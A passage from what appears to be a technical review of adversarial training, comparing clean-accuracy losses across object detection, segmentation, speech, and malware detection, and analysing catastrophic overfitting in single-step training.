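On COCO, Det-AdvProp raised the clean mAP of EfficientDet detectors by 0.3 to 1.1 points. The smallest detector went from 34.3% to 34.7%. The detectors also gained 0.8 to 3.8 points on images with natural corruption such as motion blur. For each detector size, the researchers reported the type of attack that gave the best clean score. Adding a third set of normalization layers, so that attacks on the class loss and attacks on the box loss each had their own set, made the detector the most robust to corruption but lowered its clean accuracy.

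These results are consistent with the losses in the table above, because the normalization layers that Det-AdvProp keeps have processed only clean images, and motion blur is a much weaker test than a PGD attack. The results show that learning from altered images need not harm a detector. The harm seems to come from requiring the same network to resist strong attacks.

### Semantic segmentation

Croce and colleagues report much smaller losses for segmentation. The table gives clean scores for UPerNet trained with a limit of 4/255 on Pascal VOC and ADE20K. The last column shows pixel accuracy under the strong SEA attack at the same limit. Rows with a robust backbone use PIR-AT.

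| Dataset | Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean pixel accuracy (%) | Clean mIoU (%) | Pixel accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 2.6 |
| Pascal VOC | Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9 | 73.1 | 86.7 |
| Pascal VOC | Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8 | 75.5 | 88.6 |
| Pascal VOC | Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7 | 75.2 | 88.6 |
| ADE20K | Ordinary | 2 | 128 | 73.4 | 36.4 | 0.4 |
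| ADE20K | Robust | 2 | 128 | 72.0 | 34.7 | 45.9 |
| ADE20K | Ordinary | 5 | 128 | 68.0 | 26.1 | 52.2 |
| ADE20K | Robust | 5 | 128 | 70.5 | 31.7 | 55.5 |

A standard UPerNet has 93.4% pixel accuracy and 77.2% mIoU on Pascal VOC. The PIR-AT model with five attack steps has only 0.7 points lower pixel accuracy. Its mIoU is 2.0 points lower based on the table, or 1.3 points lower based on the 75.9% that Croce and colleagues report elsewhere.

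The pixel figure understates the loss on objects. Halmosi and colleagues noted that about 74% of the pixels in the Pascal VOC validation set are background. If all the additional errors fell on the other 26%, the model would lose 2.7 points of accuracy on objects.

Croce and colleagues' main results for ADE20K do not include a standard model for comparison. The two-step model with an ordinary backbone is a reasonable substitute, because it has almost no robustness and the equivalent model on Pascal VOC had the same pixel accuracy as the standard model. Compared with this substitute, PIR-AT with five steps lost 2.9 points of pixel accuracy and 4.7 points of mIoU (a 13% relative drop). Five-step training from an ordinary backbone lost 5.4 points of pixel accuracy and 10.3 points of mIoU (a 28% relative drop).

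Other segmentation networks have lost far more. In Halmosi and Jelasity's comparison on Cityscapes, the only network with clear robustness had a clean mIoU of 42.47%, against 74.6% for ordinary training. It was trained only on altered images, with a limit on the alterations almost twice as large as the one Croce and colleagues used in training, and its architecture was older. Losses range from about one point to 32 points of mIoU, so no single figure describes segmentation.

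### Speech and other audio

In speech recognition, adversarial training can improve accuracy on noisy speech with a small loss on clean speech. Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, added FGSM examples to the training data of an acoustic model, the part of a recognizer that matches sounds to speech units. On Aurora-4, a test set with several kinds of noise and microphone, the average word error rate fell from 11.05% to 9.49%, a relative drop of 14%. On clean speech, it rose from 3.21% to 3.51%, a relative increase of 9%.

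Joshi and colleagues reported that training against seven-step PGD, with changes of up to 0.02 per sample, raised the error rate on clean recordings by 1.17%. Whether that means percentage points or a relative change, it is at most about one more wrong word in a hundred. They started from an ordinary recognizer that already worked well, which may have helped preserve clean accuracy. The adversarially trained recognizer still got most words wrong under a long attack.

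Adversarial training can improve performance on unaltered recordings when they differ from the training data. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bioacoustics*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognize bird species by sound, then tested them on recordings made in different environments and with different methods. Adversarial training raised performance on the unaltered test recordings by an average of 10.5% relative to ordinary training.

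"Clean" therefore means different things in these studies. For CIFAR-10, clean test images closely resemble the training images. A bird recording from a new forest is clean because no attacker has altered it, but it still contains noise unfamiliar to the classifier. Training on worst-case noise may help there for the same reason it helped Sun and colleagues' recognizer in noisy conditions. Bird-sound classifiers also choose each recording's labels from a fixed list, so the result is weak evidence about transcribing sentences.

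### Malware detection

Bostani and colleagues ran the broadest experiment on malware, training more than 1,000 Android detectors over six months. They varied four things:

- **Data.** One collection, DREBIN20, has about 150,000 apps from 2016 to 2018. The other, APIGraph, has about 323,000 apps from 2012 to 2018. In both, about 10% of the apps are malicious.
- **Features.** The DREBIN representation uses 10,000 on-or-off features, most of them off for any given app. RAMDA has only 379, and they are much more densely filled.
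- **Classifier.** They compared a deep neural network, a decision tree and a linear model (a support vector machine).
- **Training settings.** They changed the attack, the number of features it could alter (from 5 to 100) and the share of malicious apps it altered (from 10% to 100%).

They trained with two feature-space attacks, PGD and JSMA, and two realistic attacks, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid. Realistic attacks take longer, so they trained with those only on the smaller collection.

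Clean performance in this experiment is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A detector that catches 80 of 100 malicious apps and raises 20 false alarms has 80% precision, 80% recall and an F1 of 80%. With 60 false alarms, its precision drops to 57% and its F1 to 67%.

With DREBIN features, the neural network's F1 rose slightly after PGD training, from 88.9% to 89.7%, while the linear model's fell from 86.1% to 72.6%. The difference is not explained by the limits on altered features, which were 50 for the network and 100 for the linear model. The network still scored 88.9% with a limit of 80, and the linear model had already fallen to 76.2% with a limit of 65. The network's small rise may be chance, since Bostani and colleagues found that F1 can vary between training runs with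 identical settings.

The next table compares PGD training with training on EvadeDroid's realizable examples. Both use half of the malicious apps, and robust accuracy is measured against EvadeDroid.

| Features | Model | Features the attack may alter | Standard F1 (%) | F1 after PGD training (%) | Robust accuracy after PGD training (%) | F1 after EvadeDroid training (%) | Robust accuracy after EvadeDroid training (%) |
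|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Neural network | 80 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 29.6 | 90.4 | 17.7 |
| DREBIN | Linear | 65 | 86.1 | 76.2 | 52.6 | 85.5 | 6.5 |
| DREBIN | Decision tree | 85 | 81.4 | 78.9 | 6.2 | 83.6 | 6.2 |
| RAMDA | Neural network | 50 | 82.8 | 81.7 | 59.4 | 82.3 | 84.8 |
| RAMDA | Linear | 65 | 71.3 | 51.0 | 76.7 | 71.2 | 23.3 |
| RAMDA | Decision tree | 30 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 52.9 | 78.6 | 41.7 |

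Training on EvadeDroid's realizable examples never lowered F1 by more than about one point, and training on PK-Greedy's never lowered it by more than two. Bostani and colleagues suggest that training on feature vectors no app could have creates an artificial overlap between the classes, and that the detector loses accuracy on real apps by fitting impossible ones. This agrees with the small-norm prediction that malware detectors trained on working files need not lose clean accuracy.

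The robustness columns suggest that the linear models kept their F1 simply because the training changed them very little. With DREBIN features, EvadeDroid training preserved the linear model's F1 but left its robust accuracy at 6.5%. The neural network with RAMDA features is much stronger evidence for the small-norm view. It lost half a point of F1 and reached robust accuracy of 84.8% against EvadeDroid and 86.0% against PK-Greedy, which it had not seen in training.

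Adversarial training can lower the clean accuracy of neural networks that read file contents. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Magika, a network that identifies a file's type. Gmail uses it to decide which malware scanner should examine an attachment. Adversarial training lowered Magika's clean accuracy from 99% to 97%, which triples the number of misidentified files. Accuracy fell below 90% as the attack used in training grew. Magika does not itself judge whether files are malicious, so this is only indirect evidence about malware detectors.

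### Conflict between clean and altered examples

The usual explanation for the drop in clean accuracy is that a model has to give up accurate features that an attacker can manipulate, as in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. Dong and colleagues looked for a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from altered ones in a detector. They took an SSD model trained with Zhang and Wang's method, trained it for a few more steps on one batch, and measured how the loss changed on another. Training on clean images usually lowered the loss on other clean images but raised it on altered ones, and training on altered images usually raised the loss on clean ones.

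They also compared the gradients for the two kinds of image. If g_c is the gradient for clean images and g_a the gradient for altered ones, a small training step of size η on altered images changes the clean loss by about

$$L_c(\theta - \eta\, g_a) - L_c(\theta) \;\approx\; -\eta\; g_c^{\top} g_a$$

When the product of the gradients is negative, learning from altered images increases the clean loss. Dong and colleagues found some negative values in the first few layers and large positive values elsewhere. They took the large positive values as a sign of interference too, because they expected the two gradients to be nearly unrelated in a well-trained robust model. But by the formula, a positive product means a small step helps with both kinds of image. The loss measurements are therefore better evidence of conflict than the gradients.

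Dong and colleagues built RobustDet on the idea that separate weights should help if one set has to serve two conflicting purposes. A small network called a discriminator predicts whether an image is clean or altered, and the detector mixes several sets of filters based on that prediction. On Pascal VOC, RobustDet's mAP was 75.4% on clean images, only 2.1 points below standard SSD, and 41.5% under an attack on the class loss. Taken at face value, these results would be strong evidence that the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable.

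Li and colleagues re-tested the published model with the same limit of 8/255 and found that its mAP under attack was 0.7%, compared with 1.3% for standard SSD. They changed only the size of the PGD steps. Earlier tests had used steps of 8, the whole limit, so an attack starting from an unaltered image could only leave each pixel value unchanged or move it up or down by 8. Li and colleagues used steps of 2, which allow intermediate values. They found that the discriminator recognized only large changes, so an attack made of several small updates could get past it.

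The re-test removes Dong and colleagues' evidence that separating the weights resolves the conflict they measured. It does not refute the conflict itself, which they measured in a different model. Li and colleagues' table also shows that much of the loss in earlier detectors came from poor training choices, so a conflict measured in one of those detectors may overstate how much loss is unavoidable.

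### Attacks too weak to force a trade-off

Several models, including RobustDet, DDC-AT and the two-step segmentation models with ordinary backbones, kept their clean accuracy because they never became robust. The two-step models are the clearest examples.

Strengthening the training attack usually lowers the clean score. On ADE20K, increasing the attack from two steps to five, with a robust backbone, lowered clean mIoU from 34.7% to 31.7% and raised pixel accuracy under attack from 45.9% to 55.5%. The KITTI detector lost another 9.5 points of precision when the attack limit doubled. The linear malware detector and Magika also lost more as the attack grew. This pattern across images and program files supports the min-max view, since the attacks have little in common except that each searches for a worse input.

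Weak attacks do not explain every small loss in clean accuracy. The PIR-AT model on Pascal VOC kept 88.6% pixel accuracy under SEA, and the network with RAMDA features resisted two different realistic attacks. Both lost very little clean performance, so the adversarial training objective does not necessarily lead to a loss of ten points or more.

### Class separation

Yang and colleagues' argument about well-separated classes suggests why adversarial training might reduce clean accuracy less on some datasets than on others. The classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for an accurate and robust classifier to exist, so class overlap cannot explain the gap of about eight points on that dataset.

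Results from datasets with different numbers of classes fit this account, at least loosely. One backbone that Croce and colleagues used has 80.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet (1,000 classes) after ordinary training and 72.7% after adversarial training, a loss of 8.2 points. With the same 4/255 limit, their segmentation network lost 2.9 points of pixel accuracy on ADE20K (150 classes) and 0.7 points on Pascal VOC (20 classes plus background). The gap that Bunzel found was also much larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

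A model that has to distinguish more classes may need finer details, which a small change can erase. But these datasets also differ in other ways. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, and a shortage of data would produce the same pattern. Nobody has measured the distances between classes for detection or segmentation, as Yang and colleagues did for whole images, and it is not obvious how to do so when one image contains several objects.

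For malware, Bostani and colleagues found that detectors trained on APIGraph often had better clean and robust scores than those trained on DREBIN20. They plotted both datasets with t-SNE, which shows high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and saw a clearer gap between malicious and harmless apps in APIGraph. The labels may explain this gap, because an app counted as malware in DREBIN20 if at least four antivirus products flagged it, while APIGraph used a threshold of 15, which leaves out many borderline cases. The comparison is only suggestive, since t-SNE does not preserve distances and APIGraph is twice as large.

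### Model flexibility

The malware experiments give the clearest evidence that the loss depends on the kind of model. With the same apps, features and attack, PGD training lowered the linear model's F1 by about ten points or more, and the neural network's by about one point at most. A linear model gives each feature one fixed weight, so if attackers often add a feature that is typical of harmless apps, the model can only reduce that feature's weight for all apps, including the harmless ones it helped identify. A neural network can ignore the feature when certain suspicious features are also present and rely on it otherwise.

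A flexible model can still lose a lot of clean performance. The decision tree is also nonlinear, but with RAMDA features and a limit of 75, its F1 fell from 79.5% to 63.8% after PGD training. Among deep networks, the effect of size is less clear. Croce and colleagues' larger segmentation network had a clean pixel accuracy of 93.1% on Pascal VOC, compared with 92.7% for the smaller one. With no standard version of the larger network for comparison, its apparently smaller loss could simply reflect a better model overall.

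Where a detector's capacity sits seems to matter more than how much it has in total. Li and colleagues added layers to the backbone of Faster R-CNN and narrowed the rest of the detector, which cut the number of weights from 45.3 million to 38.5 million. On COCO, clean mAP at the 0.5 threshold rose from 55.4% to 56.5%, and mAP under attack rose from 32.4% to 33.3%. The comparison is between two robust detectors, so it does not show how much accuracy either one lost relative to ordinary training.

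### Pre-training

A robust backbone has the largest measured effect on clean accuracy in detection, where it roughly halved Faster R-CNN's loss of clean accuracy on Pascal VOC. SSD's loss fell less, from 21.4 to 18.0 points. The backbone probably helps because Pascal VOC has only 16,551 training images for detection, while a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet has already learned robust features from more than a million.

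The detector has to preserve those features during its own training. With AdamW and the normal learning rate, the detector that started from a robust classifier ended at 54.2% clean mAP, the same as the one that started as a standard detector. Reducing the backbone's learning rate to a tenth raised this to 69.7%. Chen and colleagues, who developed Det-AdvProp, saw something similar with ordinary fine-tuning. Backbones pre-trained with adversarial examples were more accurate on ImageNet, but the advantage disappeared after up to 300 epochs of detection training.

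Longer training can sometimes replace a robust backbone. In Croce and colleagues' segmentation network on Pascal VOC, 300 epochs from an ordinary backbone preserved clean accuracy about as well as 50 from a robust one. In detection, Li and colleagues found that more epochs from a standard backbone improved robustness only slightly, leaving it far below the result with a robust backbone. Even with a robust backbone and the reduced learning rate, their detectors scored roughly 10 to 19 points below standard ones on clean images. Pre-training therefore explains much of the difference between early and later detectors, but not why detection still loses more clean accuracy than segmentation when both start from similar backbones.

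## Whether single-step training collapses

A model trained with a single-step attack can suddenly lose its robustness, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. This is harder to notice than a loss of clean accuracy, because clean accuracy usually rises as robustness disappears. Researchers have tracked the failure closely in image classifiers, but the evidence from the other tasks is mostly final scores, which cannot show when a model lost its robustness or whether it ever had any.

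### The collapse on CIFAR-10

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier using FGSM with ε = 8/255. Around epoch 13, its accuracy under ten-step PGD suddenly fell, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped on both the training and test images.

Pan recorded the same event in finer detail. Accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. In three runs with different random seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. Pan saved the weights every 25 batches and found that the whole fall took about 75 batches. With measurements every 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 dropped from 44% to 11% between one measurement and the next, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

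A short attack can hide the collapse. Pan's model became more accurate under three-step PGD, reaching 86%, while PGD-10 was defeating it, so a developer who tested only with the shorter attack would have concluded that the model was becoming more robust.

Some images lose their robustness earlier than others. Pan followed 1,000 held-out images through the collapse, and 16% of those that had been robust failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The images that failed early tended to be those where the correct class initially had only a small lead over the next class. Images lost robustness in a similar order in a second, independently trained model, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

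### Why one step stops working

FGSM is reliable only where the loss is close to a linear function of the alteration δ:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)$$

The approximation is good when the gradient stays nearly the same throughout the box of permitted changes, a property called local linearity. After a collapse, the gradient changes sharply within the box.

Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction is s(8 − s)/4, where s is the distance from the original image in units of 1/255. At s = 0 the slope is 2, so the linear approximation predicts that a full step of 8 will raise the loss by 16. The actual loss at s = 8 is zero, the same as at the start. PGD with steps of 2 reaches s = 4 after two steps, where the loss peaks at 4, and stays there.

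Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found this kind of shape in cross-sections of a classifier's decision regions. After the collapse, a new boundary lay along the FGSM direction, and a small step in that direction fooled the classifier more effectively than a full one. Training kept using the full step, which had become harmless, so the model was learning from images that were effectively clean. This explains why it rarely recovers by itself.

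The model begins to lose linearity before it begins to lose robustness. Pan measured the cosine of the angle between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD-10 fell only afterwards. Measurements taken once per epoch are too infrequent to show that the cosine falls first.

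Training can also disable attacks other than FGSM. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the shortest route to the decision boundary. Robustness collapsed again, but no new boundary formed along the attack's direction. The attack's perturbations shrank until they had no effect. This supports the argument of Tramèr and colleagues, on which the min-max view relies, that a model can lower its training loss by making a weak attack fail as well as by becoming robust.

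### Random starts, GradAlign and N-FGSM

Starting FGSM from a random point in the box was the first widely used remedy, but its success varies between studies. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw plain FGSM training collapse above ε = 6/255 on CIFAR-10, and training with random starts collapse above 9/255. *Make Some Noise* (De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) found that random starts already failed at 8/255. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained with random starts still had 47.66% accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 after 110 epochs. All three results are for the same dataset and ε, so the cause of the disagreement must lie in other settings, such as the learning-rate schedule or the length of training. The combination view predicts this kind of disagreement.

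Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, penalizes the loss of local linearity directly. It adds this term to the training loss:

$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big)$$

Here η is a random point in the box, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gradients at the two points have the same direction. Reducing it requires differentiating a gradient, so GradAlign takes about three times as much computation as plain FGSM training.

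De Jorge and colleagues' method, N-FGSM, avoids this calculation. It adds strong random noise to the image and then takes an FGSM step from the noisy image:

$$x' = x+\eta+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big), \qquad \eta\ \text{uniform in}\ [-2\epsilon,\,2\epsilon]$$

Earlier methods drew the noise from within the ε limit and, after the gradient step, clipped the total change to that limit. Suppose ε is 8, the noise raises a pixel by 6 and the gradient step adds another 8. Clipping cuts the total change from 14 to 8, so the gradient step contributes only 2. N-FGSM leaves the change at 14 and keeps the whole step. De Jorge and colleagues report that N-FGSM matches or exceeds GradAlign's robust accuracy with a third of the computation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had made a similar change by omitting the clipping, which raised accuracy under a strong PGD attack from 43.57% to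 47.56% at 8/255 and prevented collapse up to 11/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that a random start helps because it makes the alterations smaller on average. But N-FGSM makes them larger and still prevented the collapse in de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, so smaller alterations cannot be the whole explanation. De Jorge and colleagues also plotted the loss around images after training and found it about as smooth with N-FGSM as with GradAlign, although N-FGSM has no term that encourages smoothness.

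De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) report in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that N-FGSM can still collapse at larger values of ε. They tested a remedy that relies only partly on an attack and also uses interval bound propagation. This method computes lower and upper limits on the value of each unit in a network when the input may lie anywhere in the box. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on the worst-case loss. Because this limit covers every permitted alteration, a model cannot lower it by making an attack miss the harmful ones.

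De Palma and colleagues combined the upper limit with a single-step attack, which prevented collapse in the settings they tested and, in some of them, matched or exceeded five-step PGD training. However, the intervals are usually much wider than the range of values a network actually takes, and training on them can lower clean accuracy considerably.

### Features that trigger the collapse

These remedies preserve local linearity without explaining why a network gives it up. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for a cause in the data. They added a pattern to every CIFAR-10 image:

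$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

Each class y has its own pattern v(y), made up of the values +1 and −1, so β is the amount by which the pattern changes each pixel value. A network can learn to recognize the class from the pattern alone. The researchers then trained with FGSM at ε = 4/255 and 6/255, values at which the original images cause no collapse. The result depended on the strength of the pattern:

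- When β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the pattern and its robust accuracy was about the same as on the original images.
- When β was much larger than ε, robust accuracy was high, because the attacker could not hide the pattern.
- When β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, an attacker can weaken the pattern from 8/255 to 2/255 but cannot reverse it. The image's own light and dark areas can obscure what remains, so a robust network has to use the original picture as well. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested each network on images without patterns and on images carrying the pattern of a wrong class. The network trained with PGD used both the picture and the pattern. The network trained with FGSM also used both until it collapsed at about epoch 8, after which it relied on the pattern alone.

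Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that the collapse is a shortcut that lets a network reach high accuracy with easy, fragile features instead of learning more complex, robust ones. They reproduced the effect on four other image datasets, with a larger network, and with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change. The experiment shows that data can cause a collapse. It is less certain that ordinary photographs cause it in the same way, because their fragile features are harder to identify than an added pattern.

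### Weight drift and backdoor-like patterns

Pan asked why further training fails to repair a collapsed model. Many training programs keep a moving average of the weights alongside the current ones. In Pan's experiments, each update moved the average 0.05% of the way toward the current weights, so the average reflected roughly the last 2,000 updates. While the current weights collapsed, the averaged model kept 44% to 46% accuracy against the PGD-10 attack.

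Pan then evaluated models at points on the straight line between the average and the current weights. After the collapse, moving along this line destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%. Training therefore has almost no gradient to push the weights back, and Pan concludes that they drift away under random noise. Part of this finding follows from the earlier ones, because the loss is measured on a single-step attack that no longer works on the collapsed model. The comparison still shows that a robust model remains close to the collapsed one.

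This suggests a simple repair, resetting the current weights to the average whenever accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than a set amount. Pan added these resets to a single-step method whose loss also keeps the outputs for clean and altered images similar. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs collapsed without resets, despite identical settings, and none collapsed with resets. With resets, accuracy under AutoAttack reached 50.45%, close to the 50.49% that Pan and Yao measured for PGD training with weight averaging. Resets do not work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too.

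*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a small pattern in the training data so that the model learns to give a certain answer whenever the pattern appears. It proposes that FGSM alterations come to contain a faint pattern for each class, which the collapsed model uses to identify the correct class. This would explain how a model can be more accurate on images altered by FGSM than on clean ones.

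One test of the backdoor account added a training term that rewarded the network when the direction of an FGSM alteration differed from the recent average for its class, which should keep a consistent pattern from forming within each class. Without this term, training ended with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD-10. With it, the final scores were 44.15% and 33.99%. The result supports the backdoor account, but the term also changes the gradients in general, so the missing pattern may not be the only reason it works. Training a collapsed model on clean images also restored some robustness, though the collapse soon returned.

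In the same research group's study of error amplification, Zhao and colleagues divided each batch into four groups by the model's confidence in the correct class, and raised ε from 8/255 to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training tolerated the larger attack on high-confidence images but was more likely to collapse when it was applied to low-confidence ones. This agrees with Pan's finding that images on which the correct class has only a small lead lose their robustness first. On both accounts, the risk of collapse depends on the data and how well the model has learned them, as well as on the attack.

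### What a training log must show

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's definition of catastrophic overfitting requires a sudden rise in accuracy under the training attack and a sudden fall under a stronger attack, on both training and test data. A low score under a multi-step attack is therefore not enough to identify it. Readers can use a training log to distinguish three kinds of failure that may end with similar test scores.

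| Failure | Accuracy under the training attack | Accuracy under a long attack, training data | Accuracy under a long attack, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic overfitting | Stays high or jumps | Rises at first, then suddenly falls | Rises at first, then suddenly falls |
| Training attack too weak from the start | High, because the attack does little damage | Never rises much | Never rises much |
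| Robust overfitting | Keeps rising on training data | Keeps rising | Rises at first, then slowly declines |

The two attacks must have the same perturbation set. If a model trained with ε = 1/255 fails at 8/255, it may never have learned to resist such large changes. The long attack must also be strong enough, as the 86% under three-step PGD in Pan's experiment shows. Clean accuracy helps little because it is high both after a collapse and after training with an ineffective attack.

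One measurement per epoch is enough to detect a collapse after it has happened. Reporting only the last epoch, or the one with the best validation score, leaves out the evidence of a collapse.

### Object detection

Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared single-step and five-step training on their four-frame detector for cars and pedestrians. The single-step version started from random noise and took one FGSM step, with ε = 5/255. The table gives mAP on the nuScenes driving dataset. Both the noise and the patch are universal (the same for every image).

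| Training | Clean mAP (%) | Noise, 5/255 | Noise, 10/255 | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.55 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Single-step, on noise | 27.51 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 2.72 |
| Five-step PGD, on noise | 27.10 | 25.78 | 20.69 | 12.83 |

Universal noise is a fairly weak attack because it cannot adapt to each image, yet it defeated the detector trained with a single-step attack as thoroughly as the ordinary detector. When the detector was trained on the same data with a five-step attack, the noise barely changed its mAP. The single-step detector therefore failed because of the attack used in training, not because the detector is generally unable to learn robustness.

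Pavlitskaya and colleagues blame catastrophic overfitting. Their final scores fit that explanation, but would fit equally well if the attack had been too weak from the start. They report neither a training curve nor the detector's accuracy under the single-step attack, either of which would help decide between the two explanations. Even for five-step training, they had to increase the attack's step size drastically before it worked. This favours the weak-attack explanation, since it suggests that a single step may have done little damage at any point in training.

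### Semantic segmentation

Croce and colleagues trained with at least two attack steps, so their results concern very short attacks rather than single-step ones. Their two-step model for ADE20K, trained from an ordinary backbone with ε = 4/255, had 73.4% pixel accuracy on clean images. Under SEA, a strong segmentation attack, its accuracy was 58.5% at 0.25/255, 27.5% at 0.5/255 and 0.8% at 1/255, a quarter of the limit used in training. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained model on Pascal VOC fell similarly, from 93.4% on clean images to 70.0%, 31.1% and 4.9%.

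On Pascal VOC, two-step models trained from an ordinary backbone were robust after 300 epochs but not after 50, which suggests that robustness never developed in the short runs. If the two-step attack tended to cause a collapse, six times as much training would have made one more likely. Starting from a robust backbone also produced a robust segmentation model after 50 epochs, so the attack did not destroy existing robustness. Without the training curves, we cannot rule out a collapse followed by recovery, but slow learning from a weak attack is the simpler explanation.

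Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, also attribute the failure of single-step training in segmentation to weak attacks. One step cannot make the network misclassify enough of an image's pixels to produce useful training examples. Nearly the reverse happens on CIFAR-10, where a single step is strong enough to teach robustness until the network learns to resist single-step attacks but not stronger ones.

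Gu and colleagues' comparison of three-step and seven-step training does show a form of overfitting to short attacks. The table shows mIoU for the segmentation network PSPNet at ε = 8/255 as the PGD test attack gets longer.

| Dataset and training | Clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, three-step PGD | 71.28 | 28.79 | 17.3 | 9.29 | 3.95 |
| Cityscapes, seven-step PGD | 69.85 | 26.00 | 24.75 | 23.86 | 22.8 |
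| Pascal VOC, three-step PGD | 74.51 | 20.04 | 17.34 | 15.84 | 13.89 |
| Pascal VOC, seven-step PGD | 74.99 | 21.79 | 19.39 | 17.99 | 16.97 |

On Cityscapes, the model trained with three steps looks slightly better under a ten-step attack but far worse under a 100-step attack. It resists the perturbations that a short attack finds, but not those that a longer attack finds in the same perturbation set. The difference is small on Pascal VOC, so the effect depends on the data even when the task and architecture are the same.

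That pattern resembles the end of a catastrophic collapse, but the scores don't show a sudden change during training. Mixed batches could also be the cause, because Gu and colleagues altered only half of each batch, and training this way may lead networks to mask their gradients. Even the steady scores after seven-step training may therefore overstate robustness, as the scores of other mixed-batch models did.

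### Speech recognition

Sound waves are continuous and allow gradient steps, so a speech recognizer seems to meet the conditions for collapse. Sun and colleagues trained on FGSM examples and Joshi and colleagues on seven-step PGD, but their scores can't be used to compare the two methods because Sun and colleagues tested on natural noise rather than a multi-step attack.

A test with natural or random noise would probably miss a collapse. The collapsed image classifier in Zhao and colleagues' study of backdoors had 83.16% accuracy on images with random noise, even though PGD-10 fooled it every time. A speech recognizer that works well in traffic noise could be just as vulnerable to noise chosen by an attacker.

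A collapse of single-step training would matter in practice for the system in *aaeCAPTCHA* (Hossen and Hei, 2022). Websites use spoken puzzles to keep out automated programs, and this system adds PGD noise to the puzzles so that speech recognizers mistranscribe them. Hossen and Hei consider adversarial training as a way for an attacker to break the system. An attacker who trained a recognizer with FGSM might get excellent results on FGSM noise but still fail on the puzzles, whose noise comes from a multi-step search.

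### Malware detectors with binary features

On the small-norm view, catastrophic overfitting requires a gradient step on continuous inputs, so training on program files should not produce it. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts FGSM to features that are either 0 or 1. Its versions keep FGSM's name, but all of them take 50 steps, so the study does not compare single-step with multi-step training and does not test this prediction.

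It does compare attacks that search in different ways. Each Windows program had 22,761 features, recording which operating-system functions it calls. To preserve the program's behaviour, an attack could add calls but never remove them. Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained the same neural network with four attacks:

- **Fixed rounding** takes 50 gradient steps of 0.02, which is just enough to carry a feature from 0 to 1, and then rounds every feature using a fixed threshold.
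- **Random rounding** takes the same steps but draws a random threshold for each feature.
- **Many features per step** switches on every feature whose gradient is large compared with the others.
- **One feature per step** switches on only the feature with the largest gradient.

The table gives the evasion rate, the percentage of malicious files that the detector classifies as harmless.

| Training attack | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Many features per step | One feature per step |
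|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 |
| Random rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Many features per step | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| One feature per step | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 |

The detector in the last row resists its own training attack almost perfectly but fails completely against fixed rounding. The training attack adds one feature per step and can add at most 50, whereas the rounding attacks can add thousands. The detector was therefore trained against small changes and tested against much larger ones, like an image classifier trained with a small ε and tested with a large one. Although the result resembles catastrophic overfitting, the ordinary detector also failed against fixed rounding, so there is no sign that training produced robustness to that attack and then lost it.

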